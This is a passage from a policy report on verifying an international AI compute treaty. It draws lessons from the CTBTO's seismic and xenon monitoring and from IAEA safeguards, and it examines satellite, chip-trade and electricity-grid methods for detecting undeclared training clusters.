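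That has worked where such a service exists, but the CTBTO reports that upkeep has been a significant challenge in developing countries where the station doesn't belong to a larger network with its own maintenance programme. During 2025, two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan came back into operation. Stations in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka needed work to stabilise them, and the CTBTO bought new equipment for Bangladesh, Djibouti, Morocco, Peru and the Philippines. Much of the help comes from donors. The European Union was already supporting selected auxiliary stations in 2012, and in 2020 it again decided to fund their maintenance. Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan contribute too. This support may have begun as emergency help, but it has become a second source of regular funding, which lasts only as long as the donors are willing to provide it.

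The overall loss of data is modest. Auxiliary stations delivered 84% of their data in 2024, compared with 88% for the primary seismic stations, which the CTBTO pays to run. Still, 84% is equivalent to about 17 of the 110 certified stations sending nothing all year, and the gaps are likely to be in poorer countries, where there may be few other stations nearby.

The designers of an AI network would also be tempted to buy the equipment and leave the host to pay the running costs. These would probably be higher than for a seismometer, because the instruments would need updating for new chips. A common fund should therefore pay for upkeep from the start, at least in poorer countries. If members paid in proportion to their declared compute, the states that create most of the work would pay most of the bill. But every state would also have a small extra reason to declare less compute than it has,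 so dues based on the UN scale of assessments may be safer.

### What states get in return

Most signatories will never be suspected of testing a nuclear bomb and have little to fear from a neighbour's test. They still have reasons to take part, and the CTBTO has worked hard to give them more.

The basic benefit for signatories is access to all the data that the stations send to Vienna, whether or not they host a station. But the data are of little use to a government with nobody who can read a seismogram. In 2022 the CTBTO started a programme called National Data Centres for All, which has since helped 17 states to set up or revive a national data centre and has given equipment to 19. The two newest centres, in 2025, were in Somalia and Latvia. The CTBTO also supplies free analysis software called "NDC in a box", and about 560 people attended its 24 training events that year. A programme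 for technical experts brought 16 people from countries such as Ghana, Iran and Uganda to the meetings where members discuss how the system should work.

Tsunami warnings are the easiest benefit to explain to a finance ministry. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed more than 230,000 people, the CTBTO began sending data to warning centres in near real time. CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning* lists agreements with 23 centres in 22 countries and reports a time gain of up to three minutes over some other sources. Three of those countries, Cuba, Honduras and Myanmar, host no IMS station, so the warnings are more an incentive to sign the treaty than to host. They may have helped to persuade Cuba, whose science minister mentioned earthquake warnings when she announced in 2019 that Cuba was making progress towards signing. Cuba signed and ratified in 2021, and made its tsunami agreement in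 2025.

The same data also has other uses. According to CTBTO (2026), stations can track radioactive material after a nuclear accident, and researchers use the recordings to study whales and the timing of monsoon rains.

Unlike other members, hosts get training for their technicians, often during visits by CTBTO staff, and a well-maintained instrument for their scientists. Hosting could also help a state win a seat on the 51-member executive council, which will decide on requests for on-site inspections once the treaty is in force. Each region must fill at least a third of its seats with states chosen for their relevant nuclear capabilities, and it may also count the number of stations they host. The council doesn't exist yet, so for now hosts gain prestige and expertise but no formal vote.

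An AI network would need to offer something similar, but its own readings are less promising, since Peru gains nothing practical from knowing how much power a data centre in Virginia draws. Warnings about AI itself might be more useful. A country without AI companies would want to know early that a new model can break into widely used software, and it could use help testing the models that its banks and hospitals buy. The AI institutes already do this kind of work, so they could probably provide these benefits before they supplied any verification data.

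### The institutes' network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members dropped the word "safety" from its name and made the United Kingdom the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members now concentrate on the science of measuring what advanced AI can do. Comparable measurements would be useful for verification, but the members have not asked the network to check whether states keep an agreement.

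The members' legal powers vary widely. The EU's member, the European Commission's AI Office, is a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundredth of the reference agreement's threshold, and the Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. The notification duty is the closest thing in the network to a legal duty to declare training runs, but it covers only models that developers place on the European market. It would not cover a model that a company or government kept for its own use elsewhere.

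The other institutes depend largely on consent. The UK AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US standards agency NIST and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Australia's institute is an advisory body with no AI-specific law behind it. France's institute brings together existing public agencies and has no separate legal status. None of these bodies could order a company to open a data centre to foreign inspectors, so a treaty would have to give that power to them or to another body.

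Their budgets are uneven as well. The UK institute has had about £66 million a year, well over half of what the CTBTO spends worldwide. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, and Australia's has A$29.9 million over four, or about A$7.5 million a year. That could pay for a small team of specialists and some computing time, but hardly for a permanent inspection service.

The American member's stated purpose could make it harder to bring in China. NIST writes in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the American centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Beijing seems unlikely to accept test results from a body with that aim, and Washington would probably be just as reluctant to accept them from a Chinese body with the opposite aim.

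### Who is outside, and what they have joined

China is the most important country missing from the network. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese research institutions launched in February 2025, is a possible partner. India, Israel, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates are also missing. Germany and the Netherlands take part only through the EU.

China has meanwhile backed a separate organisation. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based there. *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, describes an independent intergovernmental body intended to promote cooperation and global governance, keep AI development safe and fair, and narrow the gap between countries that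 have AI and those that don't. The report mentions no duty to declare computing power, test models or admit inspectors. The organisation could still matter for verification because it is intergovernmental and has a formal founding agreement, which the institutes' network lacks, and because its members include China, the state the network most needs.

The Paris Declaration has more detailed commitments. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November 2026. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In the text, published as Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise to:

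- build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks;
- publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, in a shared public repository;
- share information about serious incidents and develop early warning systems.

The developers also promise to disclose their models' known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to have ways of shutting their models down, including during training. The governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. The signatories name verification among the areas that urgently need results, and think the institutes' network could help make evaluation results comparable across regions. But they don't say who would verify what, and phrases such as "where appropriate" leave the companies much discretion. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the declaration, nor did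 Google or Meta.

The United States belongs to the institutes' network and China to the Shanghai organisation, and neither has joined the Paris Declaration. The test-ban system has done better at involving both countries, which have signed the treaty, host stations and send data to Vienna, though neither has ratified it.

The easiest way to bring the two groups together may be through states that belong to both or are on good terms with both. Singapore, for example, is in the institutes' network and works closely with both Washington and Beijing. It could host a technical exercise that Chinese scientists attend as guests before the question of membership is settled. The CTBTO has done something similar with Pakistan, which has never signed the treaty but has long attended meetings as an observer.

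### Where the chips are

There is no complete public list of AI clusters. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), collected what they could find up to March 2025. In their data, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance, China about 15%, and all other countries about 10%. They estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and China's true share could well be higher because Chinese owners have good reasons for secrecy. Companies have also since announced very large data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but computing performance is clearly concentrated in the United States and China.

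The remaining tenth still matters because, if only the United States and China hosted instruments, a developer could move a large run to a third country. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that by around the start of 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100s. A tenth of that is 1.5 million, which at 4×10^14 operations a second each would perform 6×10^20 operations a second and reach 10^27 in about 19 days. These chips are scattered among many owners and couldn't all work on one model, but their combined capacity is enough for more than a dozen runs a year of the size that the reference agreement covers.

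American cloud companies own much of the computing power outside the United States. A data centre in Sydney may be subject to Australian law while its owner in Seattle controls the chips and logs. The test-ban treaty assigns each monitoring station to a state, nearly always the one where the station is located. An AI agreement could use the same rule, but it would need to settle who is responsible for a cluster when the cluster, its owner and its customer are in three different countries.

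### Australia's offer

In September 2026 the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published *AI needs trust*, which argues that states without leading AI companies would make good verifiers. The article is a proposal to the Australian government, not official policy. It recommends that Australia's AI Safety Institute and the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, which handles the country's nuclear and chemical treaty obligations, jointly plan a research programme on AI verification. Universities, start-ups and data-centre operators could take part. The office has expertise in verification and the institute in AI, but neither is currently responsible for verifying AI agreements.

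The central argument for Australia as a host is that it has little incentive to misuse the role. A country with leading AI companies might go easy on them, or use inspections to learn its rivals' methods. Australia has no such company to protect, and no advanced AI programme that could use a stolen secret. It has also served the test ban well. When a single state was blocking the treaty text in Geneva in 1996, Australia took it to the UN General Assembly. It now hosts 21 IMS facilities, the third most of any country, including some in places with few other possible hosts, such as Antarctica and the Indian Ocean.

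The article concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust Australia equally, because Australia is a US ally. A Chinese data-centre operator would worry more about its secrets reaching Washington than about what an Australian inspector might do with them at home. Australia has no AI companies, but that doesn't reduce this risk, because Australia shares intelligence closely with the United States through Five Eyes. The Australian institute also plans joint evaluations with Anthropic and the American, British and Japanese institutes, which will teach its staff a great deal but tie them more closely to one side.

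Norway, a NATO member with an American-funded seismic array, had a similar problem but was still useful to the Group of Scientific Experts, because Soviet scientists could check its readings against those of other stations. Australia could be credible in the same way wherever others can repeat its work. For example, if it developed a monitoring method and published the design and test data, Chinese engineers could try the method on their own hardware.

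Australia could also offer a place for trials. The Lowy Institute counts 160 data centres in the country and 90 more in development, and suggests that the government support voluntary pilots in which operators install monitoring instruments and let researchers in. Many of these buildings probably hold ordinary servers, so fewer are suitable. But designing instruments into a new building is much cheaper than adding them later, and Australia has the chance to do this in the centres still in development.

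An institute also needs skilled staff. People who have run a training job on 100,000 chips know how such a job normally behaves and where an operator could hide a second one, but most of them work for a few companies in the United States and China. A state without such companies has fewer conflicts of interest but also fewer experts. It could hire some, as the UK institute has done, though A$7.5 million a year will not pay for many at AI companies' salaries.

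To carry out inspections inside China, Australia would need a partner that Beijing trusts. A joint team from Australia and, say, Brazil would be harder for either side to dismiss than a team from one country, provided that both countries' inspectors saw the same evidence. States without AI companies are reasonable candidates for part of this work because they are free from commercial interests, but they aren't necessarily neutral, and a verifier for the two leading AI powers needs to be largely neutral as well as largely free from commercial interests.

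### Why willing hosts are not enough

A seismic station is useful almost anywhere because the Earth carries the signal to it. North Korea has never signed the test-ban treaty and hosts no IMS station, but stations in other countries detected all six of its nuclear tests. About 20 of them recorded the first test in 2006, although its yield was below a kiloton. More than 100 contributed to the analysis of the much larger test in 2017. A station in Bolivia or Mongolia can help monitor a country that has refused all cooperation, and each new host improves the coverage of its neighbours.

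An instrument that reads a data centre's power supply or network traffic covers only that data centre, so one in Nairobi provides no data on a cluster in Inner Mongolia or Texas. The most valuable hosts for an AI network are therefore the states with the most chips, which also have the most to hide and the least need of free software or training courses. The CTBTO could start with willing countries and add others later, and its network works reasonably well without the stations planned for Pakistan. An AI network that did the same could sign up a hundred countries and still miss most of the world's computing power.

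Hosts are also harder to replace for AI verification than for nuclear test monitoring. When Sri Lanka told the CTBTO in February 2025 that it could not host a large inspection exercise, Namibia agreed to take its place. If China refused instruments, no other country could host them on its behalf. China and the United States could each demand major concessions for taking part, and each would probably wait for the other to join first.

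States with few chips can still test models, train inspectors, pay dues and sit on the body that weighs the evidence. Some also control an important part of the chip supply. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips, so records from both would help to show how many exist. Taiwan's production records are perhaps the best in the world, but it probably could not sign the agreement under its own name, because it isn't in the United Nations and China regards it as a province.

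## Detecting undeclared activity from a distance

A nuclear test releases its energy almost instantly, and some of that energy travels thousands of kilometres through the ground. Foreign stations can record it without the tester's cooperation. A large AI training run uses a comparable amount of energy but gives it off over months as warm air and water. To find an undeclared cluster, outsiders need satellite images, electricity records and trade data, and the suspected state controls some of the best of this evidence.

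### From a tremor to a point on the map

Every nuclear explosion since 1980 has taken place underground. *CTBTO*, a technical guide written mostly by staff of the International Data Centre (IDC), explains why a secret test would probably be underground too (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012). A test in the air would spread low-frequency sound and large amounts of radioactive material, and a test in the sea would send a clear signal to underwater microphones. An underground test may release very little into the air, but it would still shake the ground.

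The fastest seismic waves are P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock in the direction they travel. They take about six minutes to reach a station 3,300 km away and about ten to reach one 6,700 km away, so analysts can use the differences in arrival time between stations to locate the source. Four arrival times are enough in principle to solve for an event's latitude, longitude, depth and time, and extra readings reduce the error. Many stations are arrays of seismometers spread over several kilometres. Analysts can use the way a wave crosses an array to work out the source's direction and approximate distance.

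The IDC's software starts with a guess at the location and calculates when the waves should have reached each station. It compares these times with the recorded ones and moves the guess to reduce the sum of the squared differences, giving uncertain readings less weight. It repeats this until the location shifts by less than half a kilometre and the estimated time of the event by less than half a second. It then surrounds the final location with an ellipse that should contain the true one nine times out of ten.

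Stations record so many signals that some will match by chance, and the IDC uses a points system to decide what counts as an event. A P wave at a primary array scores 1.0 for its arrival time and 0.4 each for its direction and its speed across the array, for a total of 1.8. An event needs 3.55 points to enter the automatic lists and 4.6 to enter the analyst-reviewed bulletin. Two arrays give 3.6 points and three give 5.4, so in practice the reviewed bulletin requires three primary stations.

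This rule also excludes some real events. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017) describes three small aftershocks at the North Korean test site that IDC analysts had confirmed but could not put in the bulletin because only two primary stations had recorded them.

### How big it was, and whether it was an earthquake

Magnitude measures ground motion on a logarithmic scale, so one extra unit means ten times the motion. For explosions in hard rock like that of the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, seismologists use this relation between the P-wave magnitude m and the yield Y in kilotons:

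m = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y)

At Semipalatinsk, a one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45 and a ten-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 5.20. At the Nevada test site, where the ground absorbs more of the signal, the relation is m = 3.92 + 0.81 log10(Y), with Y in kilotons, so the same yields give magnitudes of 3.92 and 4.73. An explosion of magnitude 4.9 would therefore have a yield of about 4 kilotons at Semipalatinsk but about 16 in Nevada.

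Both formulas assume that rock or soil surrounds the bomb tightly. A bomb in a large cavity shakes the ground much less, so a small magnitude doesn't prove that the explosion was small.

Most tremors are earthquakes, and analysts now have better ways to recognise them than the direction of first movement, which the experts of 1958 relied on. An explosion mainly compresses the rock around it, while an earthquake shears the rock, which produces stronger S waves (side-to-side waves) and stronger surface waves. Analysts calculate one magnitude from the P waves and another from the surface waves. An explosion normally has a lower surface-wave magnitude than an earthquake with the same P-wave magnitude. In the five North Korean tests for which Kitov and Rozhkov list both, the surface-wave magnitude was 0.9 to 1.2 units lower than the P-wave magnitude. Analysts can also rule out an explosion if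 the tremor began tens of kilometres down, because nobody can bury a bomb that deep.

The IDC has no surface-wave magnitude for the first North Korean test, which had a magnitude of 4.08. For events this small, analysts have to compare P and S waves recorded at stations a few hundred kilometres away. Kitov and Rozhkov did this for all six tests and six of their aftershocks, and found almost no chance of confusing the two groups. But they warn against applying the result directly to ordinary earthquakes in the area. The method also needs stations nearby, and a large country can prevent that across much of its interior.

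### Xenon and the wind

Seismic waves can show that something exploded but not that it was nuclear, since a large enough chemical explosion produces similar waves. Radioactive xenon gas can provide that evidence, because nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, produces several radioactive forms (isotopes) of it. Xenon reacts with almost nothing, so it can seep up through cracks in the rock while most other fission products stay trapped. Forty of the monitoring network's radionuclide stations are to have equipment to detect it, and CTBTO had certified 26 of these systems by the end of 2025.

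The mix of isotopes also shows roughly when the fission happened. Half of any xenon-133 decays in a little over five days, and half of any xenon-131m in about twelve, so the proportion of xenon-131m rises as the gas ages. After 55 days, about one part in 1,400 of the original xenon-133 remains, compared with one part in 25 of the xenon-131m. To find where the gas came from, analysts run a weather model backwards from the station and see which places the air had passed over.

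Nuclear reactors in normal operation release the same xenon isotopes as a bomb. Plants that make medical isotopes can be harder to rule out as the source, because they irradiate uranium for only a few days before dissolving it, and the mix of xenon they release can look more like a bomb's. Analysts therefore need to know what nearby plants were releasing at the time, and the operators have that information.

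### North Korea, 12 February 2013

North Korea's third nuclear test shows how the methods work together. CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) reports that 94 seismic and two infrasound stations recorded an event of magnitude 4.9 at 02:57:51 UTC. Member states received the first data in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test, and the reviewed bulletin by about 17:00 the next day.

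The IDC located the 2013 test more precisely than the two earlier ones. It narrowed the location to 880 square kilometres in 2006 with 22 stations, 265 in 2009 with 61, and 181 in 2013 with 96. Both the network and the explosions had grown, so better equipment explains only part of the improvement. The treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, so inspectors could have searched the whole area in any of the three cases if the treaty had been in force.

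National bodies could check the result themselves. Geoscience Australia, the national geological agency, located the event using data from 26 of the stations. *Current topics*, from the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), shows that the error ellipse around that location covered the North Korean test site.

Evidence that the explosion was nuclear took much longer to arrive. A month after the test, no station had detected xenon from it. Fifty-five days after the explosion, a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 km from the site, picked up xenon-131m and xenon-133, and a Russian station at Ussuriysk found lower levels. According to CTBTO (2013), the ratio of the two isotopes indicated fission more than 50 days earlier, and the weather model identified the test site as a possible source. CTBTO scientists were still trying to rule out reactors and other sources when they announced the finding.

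Xenon doesn't always escape from an underground nuclear test. Stations detected it after North Korea's 2006 test but not after the larger one in 2009. North Korea had announced the 2009 test, so the missing xenon mattered little. If a state denied a well-sealed test, others might have strong evidence of an explosion but no evidence that it was nuclear.

### When the event is too small

The treaty's negotiators planned the network around a one-kiloton explosion, but CTBTO (2026) said on 17 February 2026 that it can now identify explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT. It was responding to a US accusation that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. A US official, Christopher Yeaw, put the magnitude of the alleged test at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

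The network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but CTBTO could not determine their cause with confidence from these data alone. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute, estimated their size at 3 to 15 tonnes. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Tokyo think tank, reports that NORSAR could not fix their exact location or rule out small earthquakes, because only one station, in Kazakhstan, had detected them. The hard-rock formula gives about 5 tonnes for magnitude 2.75, which is within NORSAR's range, although seismologists fitted the formula to much larger explosions. If a bomb was set off in a cavity, its true yield could have been much higher. On-site inspectors might have determined the cause, but states can't request an inspection until the treaty enters into force.

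Even so, there was some evidence for the accusation. An independent institute in a third country could examine the same recordings and publish its own estimate, and China could not have stopped it.

### Why a training run makes no such signal

A training run of 10^27 operations uses about 560 gigawatt-hours under the assumptions made earlier for the reference agreement. This is the energy of about 480 kilotons of TNT, more than three times the yield that the hard-rock formula gives for North Korea's largest test. But the cluster releases this energy as heat over 116 days, at 200 MW. The heat warms the air or water around the building, and a few kilometres away it is hard to distinguish from the heat of a factory or a town.

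In *How to Catch a GPU*, a taxonomy of enforcement methods, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider other possible signals, including network traffic and vibration. Chips constantly exchange data during training, but this traffic stays on the cluster's internal network. The traffic that leaves the building is modest and intermittent, and an operator can do without most of it. Cooling equipment hums and vibrates, but inspectors need a sensor close to the building to detect this, so it can help them confirm a suspicion but not search a country.

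Outsiders therefore have to look for what a cluster needs: a building with cooling, a supply of chips and a great deal of electricity.

### What satellites can find

Satellite images are the closest substitute for a seismic network, because any state can buy them without the consent of the country being photographed. The main sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10 MW data centre, holding the equivalent of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building is unusual. Smaller data centres use the same kinds of cooling as ordinary buildings.

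| Size in H100 equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Comparable data centres worldwide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335 to 1,325 above this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 above this size |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 above this size |

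These counts cover only known data centres and probably miss some in China. Many other buildings have similar cooling or power supplies. American cryptocurrency mines alone, of which the US government has identified 137, have an estimated capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes largely from one image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide data centres. If a state is, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they expect sites at the upper end to be difficult to conceal.

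For the reference agreement, a limit of 10 MW would be enough today. A training run that uses 560 gigawatt-hours would take 6.4 years at a 10 MW site, and nobody would wait that long for a model. But Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the number of operations chips perform per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After three years at that rate, the same run would need about a quarter of the electricity, and a 10 MW site could finish it in 19 months. A developer could also divide the run between several sites.

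Overhead power lines are another clue to undeclared data centres. In their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city. They consider it unlikely that any large data centre today gets its power through buried transmission lines. Even publicly available images show the overhead lines of aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power.

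Images can reveal a large building missing from a state's declaration, which others can then ask about, but they can't show whether a data centre is training a model or storing files. Infrared images might show that a supposed warehouse is giving off a lot of heat. Baker and colleagues suggest combining infrared imaging with inspections of suspect sites.

### Following the chips

Trade records, like seismic data, have the advantage that part of the evidence lies outside the suspected country. If a state imports 50,000 accelerators, the manufacturer and the exporting country's customs office both have records of the sale, which the importing state cannot change even if it alters its own.

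Supply-chain records are a promising way to find undeclared sites because few companies make the key parts. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors, and let international inspectors check samples instead of the full books. Baker and colleagues would also use documents from companies that supply other specialised data-centre parts, which could reveal a site even if its chips arrived by an irregular route.

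According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. The researchers attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

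A million missing chips could still complete a run of 10^27 operations together in about 29 days if each performed like an H100. They are probably scattered among many small owners rather than gathered in one secret cluster, but the records can't prove it.

Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only about 15% of the chips, although it was never meant to include small sites. Resale and smuggling make chips even harder to trace. A register that followed each chip from the factory would help, but it would have to begin with the chips already in use. Chips that a country makes for itself leave no export record. This matters most for China, whose government wants its AI companies to use domestic chips.

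### Adding up the grid

Suppose a country's grid carries 30 GW and its undeclared cluster draws 200 MW, or 0.67% of the total. If the national figures have an error of 1%, or 300 MW, nobody could find the cluster by comparing total generation with total consumption. The grid also loses a few percent of its electricity on the way to customers, and these losses vary with the load.

A 200 MW cluster would be obvious at a single substation. A substation that supplies a few neighbourhoods typically carries 10 to 100 MW, so the cluster would at least triple its load. In practice, a cluster that large would need its own high-voltage connection, where a 1% measuring error would be only 2 MW.

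The same reasoning works for much smaller loads, because the electricity entering each branch of the grid should equal its customers' metered use plus losses. If more enters, somebody is drawing power that the meters don't record. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a November study from the Canary Institute, applies this to the United States. The aim is to find training runs that a developer has split among many small sites. The smallest site considered has 16 H100s, the largest group that the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would leave unregistered. Each chip draws about 1 kW including its share of the server, and cooling adds 60%, so the site needs about 26 kW around the clock, roughly what 20 American households use.

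| Where the meter is | Typical load | Share of a 26 kW site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 115 kV transmission line | Tens of MW | About 0.1% |
| Local substation | 10–100 MW | 0.03–0.3% |
| One of the three wires of a neighbourhood power line | About 2 MW | About 1% at peak, 3–5% at the daytime minimum |
| Transformer serving a few homes | 25–50 kW | Half or more |

Parshall finds that an AI site with its own electricity meter is usually easy to spot. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW, and most of those use much less at night, whereas an AI site runs at nearly the same level all day. Among buildings averaging over 50 kW, 6 of the 796 in a set of real measurements had such a flat profile, compared with about 8 of 492,000 in a national computer model. If the measured buildings were typical, there would be about 3,700 nationwide.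 Inspectors might therefore have eight buildings to visit or several thousand, but even the larger number would be manageable.

Electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that each growing site drew 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, compared readings from about 9,000 devices on its grid with customers' meters and cut the theft by more than 80%. That comparison would not reveal an AI developer who pays for the electricity, so the utility would have to notice the site's flat load profile instead.

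Hiding a site behind the meter of a larger business is more effective. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much electricity as the hidden site, or the increase would be noticeable, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could each conceal 16 chips. Grid data can't identify which ones are hiding chips, so inspectors would have to visit some at random. If there are N possible hosts, k of them hide chips and inspectors visit n, the chance that they miss every one is about (1 − n/N)^k. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 131 hosts to finish within two years. Inspectors would need about 5,300 visits over that period, or about 2,650 a year, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

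For a run of 10^27, the reference agreement's threshold, the developer would need about 1,300 hosts, and 267 visits a year would be enough. Splitting a run into smaller pieces makes each piece harder to find but gives inspectors more chances to find one, and one is enough to expose the violation. For a run of 10^25, with only 13 hosts, inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year. The US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so even this is possible, though expensive. These figures hold only if an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips. If inspectors missed them half the time, they would need about twice as many visits.

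Koopmanschap and Barten are much less hopeful about electricity data. They argue that even a steady load of 100 kW, four times Parshall's smallest site, looks like a refrigerated warehouse or a telephone exchange. They disagree with Parshall partly because they mainly ask whether a load can be identified by its size, while Parshall assumes that inspectors can see how each customer's use varies over time and can enter the building. With that access, Parshall's conclusion seems sound for the American grid, but most of the evidence on how well existing meters detect a small load being switched on comes from one university campus.

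Neither approach covers a site that generates its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a government could in principle power a large cluster without connecting it to the public grid. Off-grid power is also becoming common at ordinary data centres, so it does not prove bad intent.

### Who holds the evidence

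An AI institute could do the satellite work with little outside help. It could buy commercial images, search them for large cooling systems and new power lines, and compare what it finds with other states' declarations. Institutes in several countries could examine the same images independently, as Geoscience Australia did with the seismic data in 2013. A false accusation would be easier to expose if rivals had the same pictures. A smaller country with a few trained analysts could do this work as well as a large one.

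Customs offices and chip makers would have to provide the trade data, which makes a few exporting countries especially important. An institute could combine these figures with the satellite results and ask, for example, why a country that bought 300,000 accelerators has declared buildings with room for only 200,000.

Grid operators have the most detailed information, but only about their own customers. They could report the load at each large substation, new connections above a certain size, and sites with unusually steady demand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think states could share this data more readily than most intelligence. The data would be particularly useful to a government that intends to keep the agreement and wants to know whether a company on its territory is breaking it. Parshall's study deals with this domestic case, in which the authorities trust the readings and the developer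 is a private firm.

A rival government can't assume the same. A state that wanted to hide a cluster could alter or withhold the load figures, and it may own the company that runs the grid. In China, two state-owned companies operate most of the grid. The United States has many utilities, most of them private, which would make a nationwide deception harder to organise, but this might not reassure Beijing, since the US government would need to mislead it about only one site. Meters on cross-border power lines are harder to falsify because both countries can read them, but they show only the net flow between the two.

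The seismologists could use national stations because other countries recorded the same waves. Other countries have no such record of a state's grid data, so outsiders would have to check it against things the state can't easily change, such as the substations and power lines in satellite images and the chip sales recorded by foreign companies.

If a country had 2,000 large substations and falsified the figures for one, inspectors who checked the meters at 100 chosen at random would have a 5% chance of visiting the falsified one. They would do better to use the images and sales records to choose which substations to visit, if the agreement gave them access.

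## Keeping national accounts that outsiders can check

Satellite images and foreign sales records can show that a state left a cluster out of its declaration only if the state has made one. Nuclear safeguards also depend on declarations, which each state bases on its own accounts. The IAEA has too few inspectors to record what happens at each site every day, so someone else has to do it. The agency reports that in 2024 its inspectors made just over 3,000 inspections and other visits at more than 1,300 sites, or two or three per site.

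### The state's books and the agency's checks

The IAEA bases its agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons on a model from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153. Each state must run a national system of accounting and control. The IAEA uses the findings of that system but must be able to verify them, partly through its own measurements and observations. The wording hardly varies between countries. Article 7 of Iran's agreement, for example, contains both requirements.

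A plant operator measures its nuclear material and reports every receipt, shipment and loss to the national authority, which forwards the changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. About once a year the operator takes inventory of the whole plant, and the authority sends the IAEA an itemised list. The list gives the material's type, quantity, exact location and form, such as pellets or powder (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors compare the list with the plant's own records, then count and measure a sample of the items.

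Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may inspect less where a state's accounting for nuclear material is effective. One of the criteria is whether plant operators are independent of the body that keeps the accounts.

Exemptions can undermine the system. States with little or no nuclear material may sign a small quantities protocol, and the original version suspended the requirement to submit a first report on what they held, along with the IAEA's right to inspect. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists 13 states that still had this version in force in mid-2025, and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about them. Countries with few AI chips would probably ask for a similar exemption. An AI agreement could excuse them from frequent reports but should still require a first count, because otherwise nobody could tell whether they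 still qualified.

The five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, follow much looser rules than the other members. They offer some of their facilities for inspection, and the IAEA chooses among them. An AI agreement couldn't copy this arrangement, because the accounts of the states with the most chips matter most.

### The material balance

The central calculation is simple:

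material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

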